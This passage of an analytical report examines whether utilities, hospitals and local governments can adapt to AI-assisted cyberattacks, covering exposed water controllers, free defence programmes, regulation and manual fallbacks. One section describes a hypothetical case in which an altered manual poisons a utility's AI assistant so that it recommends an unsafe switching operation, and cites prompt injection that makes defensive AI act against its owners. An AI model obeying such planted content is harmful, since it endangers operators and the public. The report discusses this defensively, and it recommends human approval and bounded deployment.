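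Extortion has grown faster. Chainalysis reported that claimed ransomware attacks rose by half in 2025 while total payments barely changed, remaining well below the $1.25 billion it counted for 2023. Criminals therefore earned about a third less per claimed attack than a year earlier (1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67).

This is less reassuring because criminal gangs publish the claims themselves and have reason to exaggerate, and because payments are a poor measure of harm. A hospital that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its computers, and the WannaCry attackers collected only a tiny fraction of what their attack cost its victims.

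No data series separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the closest evidence comes from investigations of individual cases. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company that counts victims of extortion, has found no fully automated attack, which matches Dragos' experience with industrial systems. But an attack in which AI did nine tenths of the work and a criminal did the rest by hand would not count as fully automated, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign worked in roughly this way.

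### Known defences that operators had not adopted

People who expect society to adapt can find a good deal of support in this record. The harm to essential services was local and mostly short. Iran's attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wrote in November, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The attackers on industrial systems mostly got in through exposed devices and weak passwords, which operators can fix without a frontier model. A small utility doesn't need better AI than its attackers if its controllers can't be reached from the internet.

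The same facts are damaging in another way, because the operators had plenty of warning.

| Date | Warning or attack |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hackers linked to Iran begin a campaign that compromises at least 75 controllers and screens |
| Early 2026 | The EPA urges water utilities to reduce internet exposure and replace default settings |
| 7 April 2026 | The FBI and six other agencies warn of new attacks on exposed controllers |
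| 22 July 2026 | The agencies update the warning |
| 27 July 2026 | Water utilities in several states begin to report intrusions |
| 19 August 2026 | Five agencies warn of AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers |

The EPA had told utilities to act "immediately" and noted that earlier attacks had forced some of them back to manual operation. Operators had 111 days between the April advisory and the first July reports, nearly as long as the shortest estimates of the adaptation buffer for AI. Their task was also much easier than preparing for a new capability, because the attackers were already using a known method. Yet more than 100 systems were still exposed. Many belonged to small utilities, where one person may look after everything from email to the treatment plant, a security executive told SC Media.

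Whatever part AI played in the July intrusions, they show that society fails the coverage test, because the worst-protected operators were easy to attack. These operators had been easy to attack in 2023 too, so AI didn't create the weakness, but attacks that took less effort would make it likely that somebody exploits it. The result of the continuity test is less clear. Most supplies seem to have survived, with some manual work and public worry, but a group that can change water pressure in several towns could probably do worse with more time or fewer scruples.

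The simple defences that worked in the Mexican case are also limited. A strong password stops an attacker who guesses passwords, but not one who exploits an unknown flaw in the login page, and models have become much better at finding such flaws since January 2026. Basic measures would have stopped most of the attacks on industrial systems in this record, but those attackers didn't need better methods.

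### Intrusions that nobody has reported

Public reports miss attacks that the victims never noticed. The Iranian group's changes to alarms could hide an attack, because a plant whose alarms stay silent may seem to be working normally. The attackers in the August advisory mainly read data, which doesn't stop a controller from running its pump. Even known intrusions can persist. The FBI and its partners wrote in 2026 that they were still seeing malicious code from the 2023 campaign on devices.

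Some attackers also wait before doing damage. FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told Congress in November that Iran, Russia and North Korea were seeking access to American infrastructure that they could use in a future crisis, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The agencies that issued the August advisory thought its unnamed attackers were probably preparing for disruption too. Such intruders cause no harm for years and then a great deal at once, so a low count of damaging attacks is a poor guide to how many networks they are already in.

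Rare events are hard to judge from a short record. If the chance of a catastrophic attack on infrastructure were 20% a year, two years would pass without one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the chance were 2% a year, that would happen 96% of the time. The absence of such an attack in 2025 and 2026 therefore favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of 1.5, which should barely change the view of someone who had good reasons to believe the higher one.

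The relevant period is even shorter because, according to Anthropic, open-weight models have rivalled Mythos Preview only since GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August 2026. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% a year, there would still be about a 95% chance of seeing none in the three months that followed. Access to the strongest closed models also remained limited throughout, so the record includes no period in which AI spread without such limits.

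AI's role in attacks may become harder for investigators to see. Anthropic learned of the espionage campaign from its own servers, and Gambit and OALABS learned how the attackers they studied had used AI from files the attackers had failed to protect. A careful criminal who runs an open-weight model on a rented machine leaves no logs with an AI company. The victim has only a compromised computer and perhaps a script, and it's often hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

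## Whether utilities, hospitals and local governments adopt better defences unprompted

The American water utilities that intruders reached in July 2026 had nearly four months' warning, and could have protected themselves with steps that need no AI. Organisations that run physical equipment have sound reasons to change it slowly, and many have very few people to do the work. Some still adopt better defences unprompted. Large electricity companies spent months asking for access to the strongest AI models, but few small utilities have the tools that a supplier offers them free.

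### Why equipment is harder to protect than office computers

Updating a controller that runs a water pump takes more planning than updating an office laptop, which a technician can do overnight and reverse if the update fails. The operator has to stop the pump or work it by hand, make sure the tanks hold enough water for the outage, install the manufacturer's update, and check that the pump still starts, stops and sets off its alarms. If the update fails, customers may lose their supply. Hitachi (2026), which sells industrial control systems, gives the same reason that operators struggle to shut equipment down for patching.

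Even scanning for flaws can be risky. A scanner on an office network sends unusual messages to every machine and records the replies. The same scan might stop a pump on an industrial network, because of the sensitivity to unexpected traffic that Sabin described. A careful operator tests on a spare controller first, or uses a tool that only listens to the network, though it may miss devices that rarely communicate. A small utility may not have a spare controller. Attackers can skip these precautions because they don't mind if a scan breaks something.

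Older controllers are also hard to secure because their designers often assumed that only staff would ever be on the network. Some accept commands from any computer that can reach them, and a patch can't easily add a login check. Substations and grid control systems often run software that is years or decades old, according to the trade magazine POWER, cited in Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). Hospitals also struggle to patch equipment, because staff can't switch off a ventilator that a patient is using.

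Cyber security also competes with more visible needs. Contractor's *Trust in Water Urges Policymakers to Prioritize Aging Water Infrastructure in 2027* reports an EPA estimate that American drinking water systems need $625 billion of investment over 20 years, or about $625,000 a year for each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems. The article also reports about 240,000 water main breaks a year, nearly five per system, and says that about a third of the water workforce will become eligible to retire within the decade. The figures come from a campaign for more water funding, but they help explain why a manager might repair a burst main before replacing a controller that still works.

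The number of operators is itself a difficulty. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants, which 31 million people depend on, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). That averages about 4,200 people per water system, but the typical system is probably much smaller because a few large cities raise the average.

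In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated the Safe Drinking Water Act's rules on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some had kept default passwords or let all their staff share one login. A missing section in a plan counts as a violation, so the figure overstates how many systems an intruder could easily enter. But the rules don't cover systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, which make up most community systems and probably have fewer staff to spare for security.

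### What operators and their suppliers do on their own

The best evidence that operators will seek out better defences comes from large electricity companies. Duke Energy, one of the biggest in the United States, and several others spent months asking the government and Anthropic for access to Anthropic's strongest models. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic gave them access to its Mythos tools in late summer. In November they were still testing the models and fitting them into their defences.

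This uptake was unprompted but late. Duke got the tool at about the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's own researchers consider comparable. Access limits caused much of the delay, since the companies had wanted the models sooner. Small utilities would have needed much more than permission to use the models.

Suppliers can improve some defences for operators that never ask. Dragos, which monitors industrial networks, uses Mythos Preview on its own products, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security companies to build its models into their tools. A utility that already buys from one of these companies may get better protection without noticing, but one with no security supplier won't benefit. Safer hardware also spreads slowly. If operators replace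 their controllers every ten years on average, a safer design that goes on sale today will be in about 5% of installations after six months.

Insurers might get operators to improve their defences by charging more, or refusing cover, when an operator keeps default passwords. That should work for cheap measures but works less well for expensive ones. In the earlier example of a $50,000 security programme, an insurer that covered only the utility's own losses could lower the premium by about $5,000 a year. If the policy also covered the customers' losses, the discount could pay for the whole programme. But a utility has little reason to buy such cover unless the law makes it liable for those losses.

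Organisations also tend to spend more on security after an attack, as Murphy and Stone point out. The July intrusions prompted a quick response, much of it from trade bodies and suppliers. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that the National Rural Water Association set up a programme with five network-monitoring companies that agreed to share information about threats and patches. This gives some support to the view that society will adapt unaided, but the response came after the damage, and information about patches is most useful to utilities that have someone to install them.

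### How many operators free help can reach

Between August and October 2026, governments and companies announced several programmes that offer operators free or subsidised help.

The White House launched Project Watershed 250 in Texas on 31 August. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing free services to water utilities during a six-month pilot, according to Sabin's *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026). Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, runs the pilot. It is meant to provide assessments and hands-on help with repairs, which are more useful to a utility with one technician than another list of flaws. The official announcement did not give the number of utilities that would join, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. If the pilot goes well, the White House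 may extend it to other states.

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, puts Claude models into the products of companies that already serve infrastructure operators. Hitachi, a founding partner, is contributing its knowledge of operational technology. Small operators don't have to learn to use a frontier model under this design, but it mostly reaches operators who buy from the partners.

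On 20 October, the consultancy Accenture, the industrial security company Dragos and the training organisation SANS Institute (2026) announced a foundation that will give software, equipment, set-up help and training to up to 500 utilities in its first phase. Water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, and the founders say there are more than 50,000 of them.

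| Programme | What it offers | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | Free assessments, repairs and tools for six months | Water utilities in Texas, with no target number at launch |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for America | Access to OpenAI's models | Open to local governments, utilities and regional banks |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Claude models inside suppliers' products | Customers of the partner companies |
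| Accenture, Dragos and SANS foundation | Software, equipment, set-up and training | Up to 500 of more than 50,000 eligible utilities |

The foundation can therefore reach at most 1% of eligible utilities in its first phase. Its founders are contributing about $10 million in money and services, or $20,000 for each utility in that phase. At that rate, helping all 50,000 eligible utilities would cost about $1 billion. That is a lot for three companies to donate but small for a government, since it is about 3% of what the EPA thinks drinking water systems need in a single year.

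Dragos seems to have run its *Community Defense Program* since about the end of 2023. The program gives American and Canadian utilities with revenue under $100 million free use of Dragos' monitoring software. By October 2026 it served just over 100 utilities, about 0.2% of those eligible in the United States. Dragos may have had more applicants than it could serve, in which case more money would help. Or few utilities may have applied, perhaps because they didn't know about the software or had no time to install it, in which case making it free was not enough. The new foundation adds equipment, set-up and training to the same software, so its founders presumably think the second explanation is at least partly right.

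The help offered to local governments is also small relative to their number. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million of credits for using Claude, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. If every recipient took $100,000, the money would cover 150 governments, though smaller awards would reach more. Participants also get weekly training and hands-on support, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. OpenAI is running a pilot to train state and local defenders too. But the United States has about 90,000 local governments, and many are too small to employ a security specialist who could attend the training.

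These companies have a commercial interest in offering free help, since a utility that relies on a product may later pay for it. They also don't claim that the help is enough. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter that urged governments to fund cyber defence and asked AI companies to give infrastructure providers "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

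### Mandatory rules for electricity and water

American electricity and water utilities run similar kinds of equipment under very different rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes cyber security standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them mandatory and can fine companies that break them. The standards cover the control centres, large power stations and transmission lines whose failure could black out a region, but mostly leave out the local lines that bring power to homes.

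The standards have created a demand for skills. SANS Institute (2026) announced a national training initiative with SERC, which oversees grid reliability in the south-eastern United States. The initiative included an August course and certification on the NERC standards. Utilities presumably send staff to such courses because auditors check their compliance. Trained staff may also spot dangers the standards don't mention, though Maschmeyer's complaint about organisations that put compliance ahead of practical security applies here too.

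Water utilities have no equivalent requirements. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check water systems' cyber security during routine inspections. As Sabin recounts, it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its legal powers and would burden small systems. A SANS Institute training session for water suppliers starts from the "absence of comprehensive regulatory requirements" and advises them to choose their own priorities. According to Greig, federal efforts have stagnated and states are writing their own frameworks.

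The water industry now wants national rules, within limits. The American Water Works Association called for nationwide minimum requirements a week after the July intrusions began (AWWA, 2026), although it had earlier joined the case against the EPA's policy. It still opposes identical rules for every system, because systems differ so much in size and risk. The day after its call, it wrote to Congress to back a bill creating an independent organisation that would write minimum requirements under EPA oversight. This arrangement would be similar to the one for electricity and would give the industry a large say in its own rules.

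Rules may partly explain why Duke Energy was asking for Mythos while small water utilities had controllers on the open internet. But Duke is also a very large company with its own chief security officer, and it would probably want better tools whatever the law required. A fairer test would compare small electricity distributors, which the NERC standards mostly leave out, with water utilities of the same size. CSIS describes the requirements across American infrastructure as fragmented and slow to follow changes in technology.

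The best argument for a water rule is that it can reach operators who would never improve their defences voluntarily. The July intruders commonly got in through controllers connected directly to cellular modems, so a short rule banning such connections and default passwords would have covered many of the systems they reached. Inspectors could check part of this by scanning the internet. Enforcement would be harder, because CISA has sometimes needed subpoenas just to learn who owned an exposed system. The smallest utilities would also need help to comply, since a fine doesn't provide the staff they lack.

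The European Union has gone further on paper. Its NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, drinking water, wastewater and health care, among others, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many missed the deadline. The directive also generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million. This spares small utilities the paperwork but leaves out many of the operators least likely to act on their own. NDTV's report of sabotaged refrigerators in small-town European shops suggests that attackers may target organisations below this threshold too.

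### Public money and staff

Voluntary programmes and rules both depend on public bodies with enough staff to run them. CISA is a federal partner in Project Watershed 250 and issues many of the warnings that utilities rely on, but it has lost more than 1,000 employees. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that federal cuts and uncertainty over grants to state and local governments leave communities more vulnerable.

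S&P Global reports that on 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The order also set up a central channel for operators, AI companies and the government to work together on patching flaws before attackers use them. A rural hospital could benefit a good deal if a federal agency chose a suitable tool and helped to install it. But the order doesn't by itself pay for staff, and Congress controls most of the money.

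AWWA's letter includes a proposal that may suit small utilities better than new software. The US Department of Agriculture already pays for "circuit riders", experts who travel between rural water systems and help with technical problems, and a bill would add cyber security to their work. One rider could then help many utilities that can't afford their own specialist. A rider who spent two days at each system and worked 200 days a year could visit 100 systems, so visiting 40,000 small systems once a year would take 400 riders. At an assumed $150,000 each for salary and travel, they would cost $60 million a year.

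Such visits would mainly fix known weaknesses, and the estimate excludes the time needed to replace equipment. Even so, the cost is small compared with the losses a single serious attack can cause. AWWA also asked Congress to renew the grant programme for state and local cyber security. Society could probably afford this kind of public capacity, but paying for it would not count as relying on the spread of AI by itself under the definition used here.

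Utilities in poorer countries can get less help. Accenture, Dragos and SANS accept only American utilities, and Dragos' earlier programme accepts only American and Canadian ones. Foreign utilities often buy equipment from the same manufacturers, so they can benefit when those manufacturers find and fix flaws, provided someone installs the updates. Open-weight models are also cheap enough for a small security team to run. But AI use remains low across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and access to the strongest closed models can depend on US government decisions. Utilities in these regions are already targets, as the attack on the Monterrey water utility shows.

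### Whether AI tools suit these operators

Even an operator with money and staff has to decide how far to trust an AI system near its equipment. In *SoK*, a review for CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) of research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) find a mismatch between research and practice. Researchers often test security measures offline, on models whose workings they can inspect, in controlled settings and against attackers with limited options. Operators have to keep a service running around the clock, with old equipment, models that a supplier controls and little time for testing. A tool that does well in a laboratory may therefore fail at a water plant, or be impossible to test there.

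Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an electricity company that gives its staff an AI assistant. The assistant reads manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices, then recommends what to do when something goes wrong. An attacker can alter one of these documents without breaking into the grid's controls. During an emergency, the assistant then recommends a switching operation that sounds sensible but is unsafe, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which makes the mistake harder to find.

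This case is hypothetical, but the method is realistic. CSIS describes attackers who feed defensive AI systems cleverly worded prompts, which can make the systems reveal information or even act against their owners' interests. If thousands of utilities use the same few models, one compromise could also affect all of them at once, whereas an attacker who studies one utility's old, unusual equipment learns less about the next utility's. The free programmes would increase dependence on shared models, although that risk is probably worth taking for a utility with no monitoring at all.

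Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the operator limits what the AI system can reach and do, requires a person to approve important actions, and keeps a way to undo them. A water utility, for example, might let a model read network records and warn about an unknown device, but not let it change a pump's settings.

CSIS thinks AI can transform American cyber defence but "will not automatically bolster defenders". Early deployments show that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, though the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. The electricity companies' trials of Mythos should provide better evidence, since they involve real operators with old software. For small utilities, the Texas pilot's results will matter more.

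### Defences that need no AI

An operator can make the cheapest improvements without any AI model, by disconnecting its controllers from the open internet, changing default passwords and practising running the plant by hand. Internet exposure is common outside the water sector too. The security company Forescout found nearly 35,000 solar power devices that anyone could reach over the internet, according to OKDiario's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026).

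Disconnecting a device has drawbacks because the connection usually serves a purpose. Suppose a technician checks six pumping stations from home through cellular modems. Without the modems, each station might need a daily visit of 40 minutes, including the drive, which would take four hours in total, or half the technician's working day. A well-guarded remote connection would avoid most of those visits, but someone has to choose it, pay for it and keep it updated. Many utilities probably left their controllers exposed for reasons like this, whether or not they had read the warnings.

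Manual operation limits the damage when other defences fail. After ransomware disabled the control software at a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, staff ran the plant by hand for 16 hours, reading the gauges themselves while others rebuilt the computers. The plant served about 80,000 people. Other utilities also switched to manual operation during the July intrusions. Manual operation requires enough trained people, and a utility whose experienced staff are about to retire may lose the ability without noticing unless it holds regular drills.

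Engineers can also build in protection that an intruder can't switch off remotely. A mechanical float switch, for example, can stop a pump when the tank is full, even if the controller signals it to keep running. The attacker may still cause an inconvenience, but can't flood the site. This kind of protection also works against flaws that nobody has found yet. The SANS Institute session recommends such engineering methods to prevent the worst consequences, along with a short list of basic controls, and presents them as practical for utilities with limited resources.
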